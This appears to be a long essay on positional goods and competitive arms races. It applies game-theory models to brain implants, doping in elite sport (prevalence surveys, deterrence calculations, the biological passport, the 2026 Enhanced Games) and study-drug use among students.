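A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*. *Progress on Tiptoe*, a 1977 review of the book in The Harvard Crimson, illustrates the idea with a man in a circus crowd who stands on tiptoe to get a better view. Soon everyone else is on tiptoe too, and nobody sees any better than before.

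*What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) shows that Hirsch himself meant something slightly different. He was interested in goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, land by the sea and jobs at the top of an organization. Economic growth cannot produce many more of these, so richer people compete harder for the same number. Hirsch expected people competing for jobs to face more and more requirements. Suppose a firm with one director's post used to choose among people with a bachelor's degree. Once every candidate has that degree, the firm can ask for a master's, and they all study for another year or two even though only one of them will get the job. An implant could become another such requirement.

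This example doesn't depend on envy, and Robert Frank, the economist who has done most to develop Hirsch's idea, also doesn't think envy is the main cause. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) points out that many important rewards depend on how one's spending compares with other people's. For example, a family that doesn't keep up with local spending on housing has to send its children to below-average schools. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues that such effects often go beyond hurt feelings and impose large economic costs that their victims can do little to avoid.

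Hirsch probably saw too much of life as competition for a fixed number of positions. Lee (2016) argues in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* that although only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, the number of companies is not fixed, and employers in many skilled professions are always looking for more people. If implants made programmers better at their work, firms might hire more programmers. The pressure to get implants would be strongest where the number of positions cannot grow, as with places at a particular university or partnerships in a particular law firm.

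### Is intelligence positional?

Frank uses two hypothetical choices to distinguish positional goods from other goods. In the first, people can have a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Most say they would take the smaller house. In the second, they can have four weeks' holiday while others have six, or two weeks while others have one. Most say they would take the longer holiday, even though others would get more.

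Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people about many goods in this way in a 1998 survey, *Is More Always Better?* According to Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa*, intelligence and physical attractiveness were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least positional. Respondents were therefore unusually willing to accept less intelligence if they would be smarter than the people around them. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional.

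People seem to value safety mostly for itself but intelligence partly for rank, which is a bad sign for brain implants. Frank compares spending on positional goods to an arms race, in which countries buy too many weapons because falling behind in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in consumption. If people cared equally about their rank in both, there would be no race. A healthy person who accepted brain surgery to become cleverer would be giving up some safety for intelligence. But the surveys asked about hypothetical choices, none of which involved an implant. Someone who prefers to be ahead in intelligence may be thinking of exams and jobs, or may simply enjoy being cleverer than others.

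### Hockey helmets

The best-known example of such a race is in the economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which begins with Teddy Green, a Boston Bruins player who suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. *Newsweek* reported afterwards that players would still not choose to wear helmets, because many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage and others feared ridicule. Don Awrey vowed after seeing Green that he would wear one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he didn't. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

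Left to themselves, hockey players skate without helmets, but they almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005). Skating without a helmet is the equivalent here of getting an implant. It may give a player an edge, but it puts his head at risk, and the edge disappears once everyone does it. The vote is good evidence of a collective trap, in which each person gains by adopting something but all would be better off if nobody did. A player who simply preferred to skate without a helmet would vote against the rule. Economists have since found similar preferences among users of some digital products.

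A rule can also change how a choice looks. Schelling observes that someone who chooses to wear a helmet may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a lawyer might seem unambitious if she were the only one to refuse an implant, but not if the whole profession had agreed not to get them.

### A model with two people

Suppose two lawyers who compete for clients are each deciding whether to get an implant. Its drawbacks, the price and the risk of surgery, total c. A lawyer who gets the implant gains b whatever the other does, and also takes p from a rival without one, because some of the rival's clients switch. If both lawyers get implants, neither takes clients from the other.

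A lawyer who adopts alone therefore gets b + p − c, and the one who refuses gets −p. If both adopt, each gets b − c, and if neither does, each gets 0. When the rival refuses, adopting pays if b + p − c is more than 0. When the rival adopts, adopting pays if b − c is more than −p. Both conditions come to the same thing:

b + p > c

Each lawyer will adopt whenever c is less than b + p, regardless of what the other does. But if c is greater than b, both end up worse off than if neither had adopted. The trap occurs when c lies between b and b + p.

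| b | p | c | Adopting alone | Both adopting | Refusing alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | +3 | −2 each | −5 | Both adopt and both lose |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | +7 | +2 each | −5 | Both adopt and both gain |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 | −4 each | −1 | Neither adopts |

When b is 2, a lawyer whose rival has an implant loses 2 by adopting and 5 by refusing. If the lawyers promised each other to refuse, either could gain 3 by breaking the promise. They would need a rule with penalties and a way to catch anyone who broke it, which has been hard to achieve with doping in sport.

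Competitive pressure is the harm that other people's adoption does to anyone who refuses. In the model it equals p, which is 5 whether b is 2 or 6. The pressure is equally strong whether universal adoption leaves everyone better off or worse off, so finding that people feel pressed to adopt something does not show that they would be better off if nobody had it. That also depends on whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks when everybody has it.

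In the model, with b at 2 and p at 5, nobody adopts if the cost is above 7, everybody adopts and benefits if it is below 2, and everybody adopts and loses in between. For healthy people, the cost of today's implants is probably at the high end. As the devices become safer and cheaper, they could start a race to adopt them well before they are worth having. Exaggerated beliefs about the advantage an implant gives could also drive such a race, at least until enough users were disappointed.

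### Many people and tipping points

In a larger group, refusing can become more costly as more people adopt. If one employee in fifty has an implant, the others may hardly notice. If most have one, the employer may set deadlines that only they can meet. Suppose someone who refuses loses 5x, where x is the share of other people who have adopted. Suppose also that adopters get b − c, or −2 as before, and that early adopters gain no edge over anyone. Adopting is then better than refusing when

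−2 > −5x, or x > 0.4

The tipping point is 40% adoption. Below that, people do better to stay out. Above it, each new adopter puts those who refuse at a greater disadvantage, until everyone has adopted.

Everyone refusing and everyone adopting are both stable, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to switch. If nobody has an implant, the first person to get one loses 2. If everybody has one, each person has lost 2, but would lose 5 by being the only one without. Schelling describes people stuck in the worse pattern as trapped, each waiting for the others to switch. In his analysis, the group has to organize a switch, but doesn't need penalties to maintain it afterwards. In this example, once more than 60% of people refuse, the others will want to refuse as well.

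Escape is harder if the first adopters gain as much from an implant as the last refusers lose by not having one. Each person then does better by adopting, however many others have, as with the two lawyers, so adoption can start without a push. An implant that helped a lawyer win cases would help its first user immediately, whereas one for exchanging thoughts with colleagues would be of little use until some of them had it too. A large group could still gain by refusing together. If 70% refuse, they lose 1.5 each, rather than the 2 they would each lose if everyone adopted. But the 30% who adopt gain 1.5 each, so anyone in the group would be 3 better off by switching. Schelling concludes that agreements of this sort need coercion or an enforceable contract.

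Tipping is also more delicate than a single figure suggests, because people differ in how much pressure they will resist. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, 10 enthusiasts will get an implant whatever happens. Another 15 will follow once 10 people have one, 25 more once 25 have one, and the last 50 once half the office does. Adoption then goes from 10 to 25 to 50 to 100. If five of the enthusiasts decide to wait until 10 others have gone first, it stops at five, even though the other 95 people's preferences haven't changed. An employer's pilot scheme or a ban could therefore have far more effect early on than a few years later.

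Pressure can also spread from one group to the next. Frank argues that when the richest Americans build larger houses, the people just below them start wanting larger ones, and so on down the income scale. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that standard economic theory would predict from incomes. Cheaper loans might explain some of that growth. Pressure to get implants could spread in a similar way, from leading lawyers to the associates who hope to replace them.

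A hockey player who goes without a helmet can put one on the next day, but people with implants can't recover most of the cost by removing them. Once a person has spent 4 on an implant that brings a benefit of 2, keeping it is better than removing it, even if everyone else would remove theirs. A collective agreement that would have helped everyone before the race may therefore come too late to undo it.

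### How much of an implant's value would be positional?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, argue that most mental abilities, such as a good memory, are worth having even if everyone else has them, so they are not purely positional. More capable people can also solve problems for the rest of society, which benefits people with no enhancement.

Shared benefits can turn a trap into a good outcome. Suppose the two lawyers, for whom b was 2, p was 5 and c was 4, are instead medical researchers, and each one's implant also brings the other a benefit of 3 through better treatments. If both adopt, each gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. Competition still drives them to adopt, but they are glad that it does. Without it, neither would get an implant, because a researcher who adopted alone would lose 4 and gain only 2, while the other researcher received the benefit of 3.

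How much a device helps everyone, rather than just giving its user an edge over rivals, would vary from job to job, so the same device could leave one profession worse off and another better off. A litigator's cleverer argument mostly helps one client by hurting another, though courts may sometimes reach better decisions because of it. A candidate who scores higher in an entrance exam takes a place from somebody else. If the first implants for healthy people were expensive, many of the early buyers would probably work in highly paid and highly competitive jobs, where much of the value of an implant comes from outperforming others. Their adoption could then start a race to get implants among people who had less to gain from the device itself.

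In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) consider what might happen if parents could freely choose their children's genes. Parents would most obviously compete over height. Tall people tend to earn more and find partners more easily because they are taller than others, so if every parent chose a taller child, the advantage would disappear and everyone would pay for more food and bigger buildings. Gyngell and Douglas think this competition would have limits, because height is linked to women's wellbeing only through health and income, and being extremely tall strains the heart.

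For mental traits, they worry about losing diversity. Parents want happy children, so many might select against genes that predispose people to depression or introversion. But people with those traits may approach problems differently, and groups whose members think differently often solve hard problems better. Each child might be happier while society became worse at dealing with problems such as climate change.

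Enhancement can be a trap even without competition. Suppose two people can each adopt an enhancement that has benefits worth 5 and drawbacks worth 4 for its user, and that harms the other person by 2 because the two now think more alike. Each gains 1 by adopting, whatever the other does, but if both adopt, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. Implants could have this effect if millions of people took suggestions from the same few AI models. For example, mixed groups of doctors and AI models would lose some of their advantage in diagnosis if the doctors came to think like the models. Gyngell and Douglas were writing about genes, and nobody knows how large the loss would be across a whole society. Still, cognitive enhancement could harm other people as well as help them.

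### Would each generation of implants make the last obsolete?

The models so far treat adoption as a single decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, asks what would happen if enhancements improved as quickly as phones and cameras. The best device available would look clunky within five years and might not work at all after ten. People now spend perhaps 20 or 30 years at the height of their powers relative to others. Sparrow suggests this period could shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which they would spend the rest of their lives falling further behind younger people with better devices.

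An enhanced person could avoid this by upgrading, but Sparrow gives several reasons why neural implants may be hard to upgrade. Some might work only if surgeons put them in while the brain is still developing, as with cochlear implants for children born deaf. Surgery can leave scar tissue that interferes with a later device. The best model might also remain too expensive to buy more than once. A government that wanted to keep everyone equal would have to renew the whole population's enhancements every few years.

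Obsolescence can harm even people who did not adopt an enhancement to compete. Someone might get an implant just to enjoy a better memory, and would still lose out when the next cohort competed for the same jobs with better implants. Sparrow concludes that it can be rational to adopt an enhancement when it is available, and also rational to prefer that nobody could have it. He suggests that societies might ban enhancements that people cannot update.

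Competition can push people into upgrades that leave them worse off, even when the upgrades work perfectly. Suppose the first implant brings a benefit of 6 and costs 4, so that two rivals gain 2 each when both adopt it. Five years later, a new model adds a further benefit of only 2, costs another 4, and leaves anyone who keeps the old one 5 worse off. Both will upgrade, since losing 2 is better than losing 5, and each rival's total gain will fall from 2 to 0. After another upgrade on the same terms, each will have lost 2 overall. A person could welcome the first implant and still wish that the companies had stopped there.

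Much depends on how fast the technology improves. Sparrow accepts that if progress took decades, being overtaken would feel much like ordinary ageing. In his later work on gene editing, *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019), he confines the argument to changes made to embryos, and says that people might update or replace other kinds of enhancement. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to that work, objects that he is speculating about rapid progress.

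Implants are harder to upgrade than a phone but easier than an edited gene. Companies can update the software without touching the brain, as Neuralink did for Arbaugh, but replacing the electrodes is harder. Owners also depend on the manufacturer staying in business. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. If the implant then stopped working because nobody made the batteries, that person would be worse off than if they had never had it.

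### When the rival is an AI

All these races are between people. If AI systems come to do the same work, a person's rank among other people may no longer decide who gets the job. Suppose a job needs only one ability, and an implant raises a person's score on it from 100 to 120. If AI scores 80, implants matter only for competition between people. If AI scores 110, everyone with an implant can outperform it, and one person's implant doesn't make that harder for anyone else. Universal adoption could then have a large benefit. If AI scores 200, the implant no longer helps anyone get the work, and the clients the two lawyers were competing for use AI instead.

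Advocates of merging have their best argument in the middle case, where people would adopt together to keep up with AI rather than to beat each other. This case might not last long, because an implant would help people keep up with an improving AI for only a limited time. After that, people could continue to compete with each other for things AI does not take from them, such as elected office, social status, or control of the AI systems.

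People will also compare an implant with the AI they can already use on a screen. Two lawyers with the same AI on their laptops would compete on nearly equal terms. An implant would give one of them an edge only to the extent that it made the AI more useful than typing or talking does.

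## What does doping in sport show about whether such races last?

Doping has persisted through decades of bans and testing, so a race can last a long time even when many of its participants dislike it. Better testing seems to have made athletes who dope more cautious without stopping them. But not all athletes take part, and estimates of the share at major events who dope in a given year range from about a tenth to more than half.

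Of the cases that have been studied, doping in sport is the most similar to the model of two lawyers deciding whether to get implants. An Olympic final has one gold medal, so whatever one athlete gains, a rival loses. Doping can also harm the athletes who do it. For example, the hormone erythropoietin (EPO) makes the body produce more red blood cells, which helps endurance athletes by carrying more oxygen to their muscles, but it also thickens the blood and can cause clots. Athletes can't see what their rivals take, so anyone who wants to compete clean has to guess whether the others are clean too.

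Even insiders disagree widely about how common doping is. In 2015 the Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which investigated doping in professional cycling, reported that one experienced figure thought 90% of the riders were still doping, while another put it at about 20%. A young rider who believes the first figure will feel far more pressure to dope than one who believes the second, whatever the true figure is.

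### What game theory predicts

Kjetil Haugen's *The Performance-Enhancing Drug Game* (2004) starts with two equally good athletes competing for a prize worth W. If both are clean, or both dope, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect W/2. An athlete who dopes alone is certain to win W. Doping therefore adds W/2 to an athlete's expected winnings whatever the rival does. Without testing, both dope and are in the same trap as the two lawyers. Haugen's model predicts that doping will be universal unless the expected punishment is large enough, and that larger prizes will make it harder to stop.

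The Norwegian sports scholar Gunnar Breivik had already argued, in *Doping Games* (1992), that the outcome depends on what athletes care about. Athletes who will do anything to win end up in Haugen's trap. Others prefer a clean contest to winning with drugs, but would still dope rather than be the only clean athlete in the race. Among these athletes, universal doping and universal abstention are both stable. A reason to trust one another matters more for keeping them clean than heavy penalties do.

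Aleksander Berentsen's *The Economics of Doping* (2002) considers rivals of unequal ability, which produces a different pattern. Suppose a favourite always beats an underdog unless the underdog alone dopes, the prize is worth 10, and doping costs 4. If both are clean, the underdog gains by doping, and the favourite then needs to dope too. Once both dope, the underdog loses anyway and does better to save the 4 by stopping. The favourite can then stop as well, which gives the underdog a reason to dope again. No fixed pair of choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, each chooses at random, with the favourite doping 60% of the time and the underdog 40%. If the prize doubles, the figures become 80% and 20%.

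This simplified version of Berentsen's model predicts a lasting mixture of clean and doped athletes, with the favourites doping more often when the prize is large. Real sport looks more like this than like universal doping. The model also suggests that testing should concentrate on winners, and Berentsen proposed making penalties depend on where an athlete finished.

### How large a penalty would stop it?

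Suppose the prize in Haugen's model is worth 6, so that doping gains an athlete 3. This is also what either of the two lawyers could gain by breaking a promise to refuse an implant. If tests catch a doper with probability q and the penalty is F, the threat deters when

q × F > 3

At a detection rate of 2%, the penalty must exceed 150, which is 25 times the value of the prize. At 20%, it only has to exceed 15.

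Sports authorities can't raise F indefinitely, because the harshest penalty they can usually impose is to end an athlete's career. If the rest of that career is worth 40, a lifetime ban deters doping only when the chance of detection is above 7.5%. Athletes close to retirement are harder to deter because they have less to lose. If the rest of their career is worth 10, the chance of detection must be above 30%.

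Frequent testing can make up for weak tests. Ten tests that each had an independent 2% chance of catching a doper would together have an 18% chance, and a penalty of about 16 would then be enough. In practice the chances are not independent, because an athlete who knows how long a drug stays detectable may be able to pass all ten tests in the same way.

### How many athletes dope?

Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, put the share of doping tests that come back positive at about 1% a year, and estimate that authorities sanction 0.6–0.7% of tested athletes. Some of the sanctioned athletes broke the rules by accident. Many deliberate dopers pass, because urine and blood tests can only find substances still in the body, and laboratories have no test for some of the newest methods.

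Surveys can cover a whole year, but athletes have good reason to lie in them. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey designed to protect athletes who told the truth. It covered 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or a no and could not tell which question it answered.

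They could still work out the overall rate. About a third of athletes get the harmless question, and half of those should say yes. If d is the share who have doped, the share of all athletes who say yes is

(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × d)

If 46% say yes, d is (0.46 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 44%. The study's estimates were 43.6% at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games. After checking how different kinds of wrong answers might have affected the results, the researchers concluded, more cautiously, that the rates were at least 30% and 45%.

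*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates from a second survey at the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. The researchers estimated that 21.2% of athletes at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. They assumed that some athletes, an estimated 32% at the World Championships, had ignored the instructions and picked a low number because it looked safe.

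The counting survey has a serious weakness. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so a clean group should have reported two true statements on average. Athletes at the World Championships reported an average of only 1.8, and Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the original analysis gave doping rates below zero. They suggest that many athletes lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. Allowing for this raises the estimates to at least 36.7% and 39.9%. The survey also implied that only 8.6% of athletes at the Pan-Arab Games took vitamins or other supplements, while other research puts the figure near 70%.

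The birthday survey could be wrong too, but careless answers probably don't explain its high results. People who answer at random say yes half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If 30% of athletes at the World Championships had answered this way, the rate among the rest would still be about 41%. More than 80% would have had to answer at random to turn a true rate of 14% into 43.6%. The counting survey's estimates depend much more on what the researchers assume about mistakes, so the higher figures seem more credible for these two events, though they remain uncertain. Petróczi and colleagues describe another study in which the two methods gave 55.4% and 12.8%, so something about the methods themselves produces the gap.

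Blood samples provide evidence that doesn't depend on athletes' honesty. Raphael Faiss and colleagues, in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes During Two Major International Events* (2020), compared 3,683 samples from the 2011 and 2013 World Championships with the patterns expected from clean athletes and from people taking small doses of EPO. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013. These estimates don't contradict a survey figure of 43.6%, because the survey covered every prohibited substance and method, while blood profiles don't detect steroids or stimulants.

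| Measure | World Championships, 2011 | Pan-Arab Games, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event (University of Tübingen) | 0.5% | 3.6% |
| Counting survey (Petróczi and colleagues) | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting survey, allowing for lost count (Ulrich and colleagues, 2023) | At least 36.7% | At least 39.9% |
| Birthday survey (Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Blood profiles, endurance athletes only (Faiss and colleagues) | 18% | No estimate |

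These competitions were unusually high-level or otherwise unusual. Sagoe and colleagues estimate from 34 studies of athletes at every level that 14.1% of competitive athletes in mixed-sport samples had doped in the past year, with a plausible range of 9% to 21%. Blood-based estimates vary greatly by country. Research from 2011 cited in *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* put blood doping at 54–99% among male athletes from one country and 21–87% among those from another. These ranges are too wide to rank the two countries, but they suggest that a race can draw in most of one national team while most athletes elsewhere stay out of it.

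Even on the lowest survey estimate of doping at the World Championships, the tests there missed most people who had doped. Only 0.5% of tests were positive, so the tests caught about 2.4% of dopers if 21.2% of athletes had doped, or 1.1% if 43.6% had. These figures are rough, because dopers may also have been tested at other times of the year, but they are close to the 2% detection rate at which a penalty would have to be worth 25 times the prize.

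### Did new rules change behaviour?

EPO raises haematocrit, the share of the blood's volume that red cells make up. Professional cycling had no test for the drug in the 1990s, so in 1997 its governing body limited haematocrit instead. The level is typically around 45% in men, and any male rider above 50% had to stop racing for about two weeks. Officials presented this as a health measure, and a rider over the limit did not count as having doped.

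The limit made the most dangerous excesses harder to get away with, but it didn't end doping. Riders could use EPO to get close to 50% and stay there, and they could dilute their blood with salt water if a tester arrived when they were over the limit. All seven of the Tour de France victories that Lance Armstrong later lost for doping came after 1997. The limit also changed who gained most from doping, because a rider with a natural level of 42% could add eight points, while one born with 48% could add only two.

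The athlete biological passport looks for the effects of doping in repeated blood samples. A single reading of 49% might be natural, but it is suspicious in someone who has been at 43% for years. The passport also uses measurements that doping pushes in opposite directions. One of these is the OFF-score:

OFF-score = H − 60√R

Here H is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, in grams per litre, and R is the percentage of red cells that are newly formed. A rider with an H of 150 and an R of 1% scores 90. After a course of EPO, H might be 165, but the body responds to the surplus by making fewer new cells, so R might fall to 0.36%. The score is then 165 − 36 = 129. If the readings fall outside the range predicted from the athlete's history, experts review them.

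Cycling introduced the passport in 2008, and other sports followed. Mario Zorzoli and Francesca Rossi, who worked for cycling's governing body, reported in *Implementation of the biological passport* (2010) that extreme values for new red cells had become much less common. This is good evidence that riders changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that they stopped doping, because the passport can miss small doses. In 2011 Michael Ashenden and colleagues gave ten volunteers small, frequent doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks, and the passport software did not flag any of them. Faiss and colleagues found a fall from 18% to 15% in athletics, where the passport was newer, but this could be due to chance.

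The passport probably still made the race less harmful. Someone who can only take small doses gains less and runs a smaller medical risk. In the two-person model, both the advantage over rivals and the harm to the user fall, so adoption may continue while each person loses less by it. Targeted testing may have helped in other sports too. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in sports that officials rate as high-risk for doping. The paper suggests that this may be because those athletes face the most tests, although it could also mean that the ratings are wrong.

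### Would athletes die to win?

In a famous survey in the 1980s, the American doctor Robert Goldman asked elite athletes, mainly in power sports, whether they would take a drug that guaranteed them victory for five years and then killed them. About half said yes, and he reported similar results when he repeated the question over the following decade. If those results were accurate, many of these athletes would dope whatever the penalty, and a two-year ban would hardly matter.

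Athletes surveyed more recently gave very different answers. James Connor, Jules Woolf and Jason Mazanov asked 212 track and field athletes in North America the question for *Would They Dope?* (2013), and only two accepted the bargain. Thirteen accepted when the drug was legal but still fatal, and 25 (12%) accepted when it was illegal but not fatal.

Goldman published little about how he ran his surveys, so it is unclear why the results differ so much. Attitudes may have changed, or his athletes may have treated the question as a test of commitment. In the newer study, which is better documented, two athletes accepted the drug when it was illegal and 13 when it was legal, even though it would kill them either way. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some athletes refuse drugs because the rules forbid them, not only because they fear being caught.

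Both surveys measure how much athletes wanted to win rather than competitive pressure, because Goldman's hypothetical drug guaranteed victory whatever rivals were taking. An athlete who would refuse that drug might still take EPO after losing several races to people they believed were using it.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company called Enhanced held the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, a competition that openly allowed doping. The 42 competitors were swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters. First place in each event was worth $250,000, and certain world records earned a $1 million bonus. Four of the 42 competed without drugs, according to Enhanced (2026), and most of the others took them in a clinical trial that the company sponsored. Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) reports the organizers' figures for the whole group: 90.5% used testosterone,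 78.6% growth hormone and 40.5% EPO. The testosterone figure equals 38 athletes, the same as the number who did not compete clean.

Three of the four clean athletes won. Fred Kerley ran the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds, Tristan Evelyn won the women's race in 11.25, and Hunter Armstrong won the 50 metres backstroke in 24.21, more than a second ahead of the next swimmer. These were modest times for athletes at this level. Mata (*Enhanced Games 2026*, 2026) notes that Kerley's time would have put him last in the Paris Olympic final, and that Evelyn's would not have got her through the heats at the 2025 World Championships.

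One competitor, Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the official record, while wearing a suit that ordinary competitions forbid. His best official time was 21.44 seconds, from 2018, so he improved by 2.9% between the ages of 25 and 32. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026) also reports that 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, on average more than six years after their previous bests.

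Improvement that late in a career suggests that the drugs helped. But one of the athletes with new personal bests, the 22-year-old swimmer Sohib Khaled, was the fourth clean competitor, and the suits may have helped some of the others. The athletes who doped had also taken drugs for less time than planned, between eight and twelve weeks depending on the account. With no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the drugs. The clean victories show only that the drugs' effect was smaller than the gap in ability between these particular athletes. In Berentsen's terms, the underdogs doped, but the favourites were still far enough ahead to win without doping.

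Open permission to dope attracted some athletes from tested sport, but money seems to have mattered at least as much. RTÉ reported that eleven had signed up by October 2025, and *Enhanced Games athletes arrive in Abu Dhabi to prepare for competition* (Webster, 2026) reported 37 by the following February. The British swimmer Ben Proud, who left with $375,000, said hearing about the Enhanced Games was like getting a lottery ticket. Cody Miller, who won two breaststroke races at 34, told GearJunkie that the $500,000 was far more than he had ever made in swimming. Many of the competitors were near the end of their careers and so had little to lose from a ban, as the deterrence calculation would predict.

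The clean competitors had more to lose by doping. GearJunkie reports that one reason they gave for avoiding drugs was to stay eligible for other events, and Kerley said that he meant to compete at the 2028 Olympics. Other organizations' penalties therefore still deterred doping at a contest that had none. *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games* (Stewart, 2026) reports that Armstrong later said eight members of the US national swimming team had asked him how to enter the next Games. Since he had entered clean, their interest doesn't show that they were willing to dope.

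So far, the Games haven't started a race among athletes elsewhere. A swimmer who stays in Olympic sport doesn't compete against Gkolomeev, so loses nothing when he goes faster. The event may also be too small to have much effect. Enhanced plans to halve the 2027 Games to three hours, with fewer athletes and lower prize costs (Edgeman, 2026, *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake*). If bigger prizes had drawn the best athletes away from ordinary sport, those who stayed might have felt much more pressure to follow.

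### How implants differ from drugs

An implant would be much easier to detect than EPO. Today's devices contain electronics and leave a hole in the skull, so a scan would find nearly all of them. With a detection rate close to 100%, a penalty just over 3 would be enough in the earlier example, compared with 150 for sport. An exam board or a chess federation could probably enforce a ban on implants with a scanner at the door. Users could easily take off devices that work from outside the skull before a check, but those devices would then help during the exam only through what the user had already learned with them.

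Easy detection helps a ban work only if somebody wants to enforce it. Sports organizers have a reason to do so because they sell contests between human bodies. Employers usually care about results and might prefer staff with implants, so easy detection could help them favour those staff. It would also show workers how many of their colleagues had implants. Athletes may dope because they overestimate how many of their rivals do, but workers would not have to guess. This could slow the race when few people had implants and speed it up when many did.

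Implants are also harder to give up than doping. An athlete can stop taking EPO, and the extra red cells disappear within a few months, though other drugs can have longer effects. Sport has been able to tighten its rules repeatedly over several decades. A profession might have only a few years when banning implants was practical, because members who already had them would need brain surgery to comply.

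Implants might also benefit people other than their users, for example by improving medical research, whereas faster sprinters do little for anyone else. A 3% improvement would create much less pressure at work than on the track, where it exceeds the gap between first and last in many finals. Few clients would change lawyers over it. An implant would have to improve performance by much more before most people lost their jobs for refusing one, although tiny advantages do matter in a few professions, such as financial trading.

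Finally, sport can keep enhanced and unenhanced competitors apart, which most ordinary work can't do. Olympic swimmers can ignore the Enhanced Games in Las Vegas, which allow doping, but lawyers without implants would have to compete for clients with lawyers who had them.

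## Have enhancement drugs set off a race at universities and work?

Stimulant drugs have not set off the race that many people expected. Only a minority of students take them to study, and misuse among young American adults has roughly halved since the mid-2010s. In experiments, people are more willing to take such a drug when others do, but their willingness stays low even when everyone else takes it.

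The drugs are prescription medicines. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) and amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall) treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil treats a sleep disorder. In 2004 Martha Farah and colleagues warned in *Neurocognitive enhancement* that competing against classmates or co-workers who used such drugs would be enough to pressure healthy people into taking them, without anyone ordering them to. In 2008 Henry Greely and colleagues argued in *Nature* that healthy adults should be free to use the drugs. They also wanted protection against coercion by schools and employers, noting that American soldiers could already be ordered to take medication.

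Many people thought the race had begun. In an informal poll by *Nature* in 2008, one reader in five said they had used drugs to improve concentration or memory. Newspapers were enthusiastic about these drugs. Of the 142 print articles analysed in *Smart Drugs “As Common As Coffee”*, 95% mentioned at least one benefit, and only 15% said it was uncertain whether the drugs worked.

### How many people take them?

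The figures that best support the idea of a race come from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire. Maier, Ferris and Winstock used it to compare 15 countries in 2015 and 2017. According to Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise*, the share of respondents who had used stimulants for mental performance in the past year rose from 5% to 14%. It rose in every country, including from 20% to nearly 30% in the United States and from 5% to 23% in the United Kingdom.

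A fourfold rise in two years is hard to believe. People choose whether to answer this survey, and those who do are more interested in drugs than most. The number of respondents also fell from 79,640 to 29,758, so the survey may have attracted different kinds of people in the two years. Maier defended the results, saying that studies of the general population find similar rates, but the best American data show much lower rates.

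Those data come from Patrick, Miech and colleagues (2026), who follow national samples of high-school students into adulthood for the *Monitoring the Future Longitudinal Panel Study Annual Report*. The share of people aged 19 to 30 who had used prescription stimulants without medical supervision in the past year fell from 7.2% in 2015 to 6.3% in 2020 and 3.9% in 2025. Although these rates include people who took the drugs to get high, the 2015 rate is only a third of that in the Global Drug Survey, where 22% of American respondents said they had taken drugs such as Adderall for mental performance.

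College students are also no more likely than others their age to use stimulants this way. In 2025 the rates were 3.1% for full-time students aged 19 to 22 and 3.2% for others that age in the study. If competition for grades were the main cause, the rate should be higher among students, unless some other motive is equally common among people outside college.

A review of 64 American studies found a similar decline. Thompson (2026), in *Adderall Misuse Falls Sharply Among Young Adults, Study Finds*, reports that 7.5% of adults under 30 misused ADHD drugs in 2016 and 3.7% did in 2023. The reviewers suggest that a shortage of ADHD drugs, which began in 2022, may partly explain the decline. When the shortage was at its worst, nearly 72% of patients had trouble filling their prescriptions. But the shortage can't explain the fall that Patrick and colleagues recorded between 2015 and 2020.

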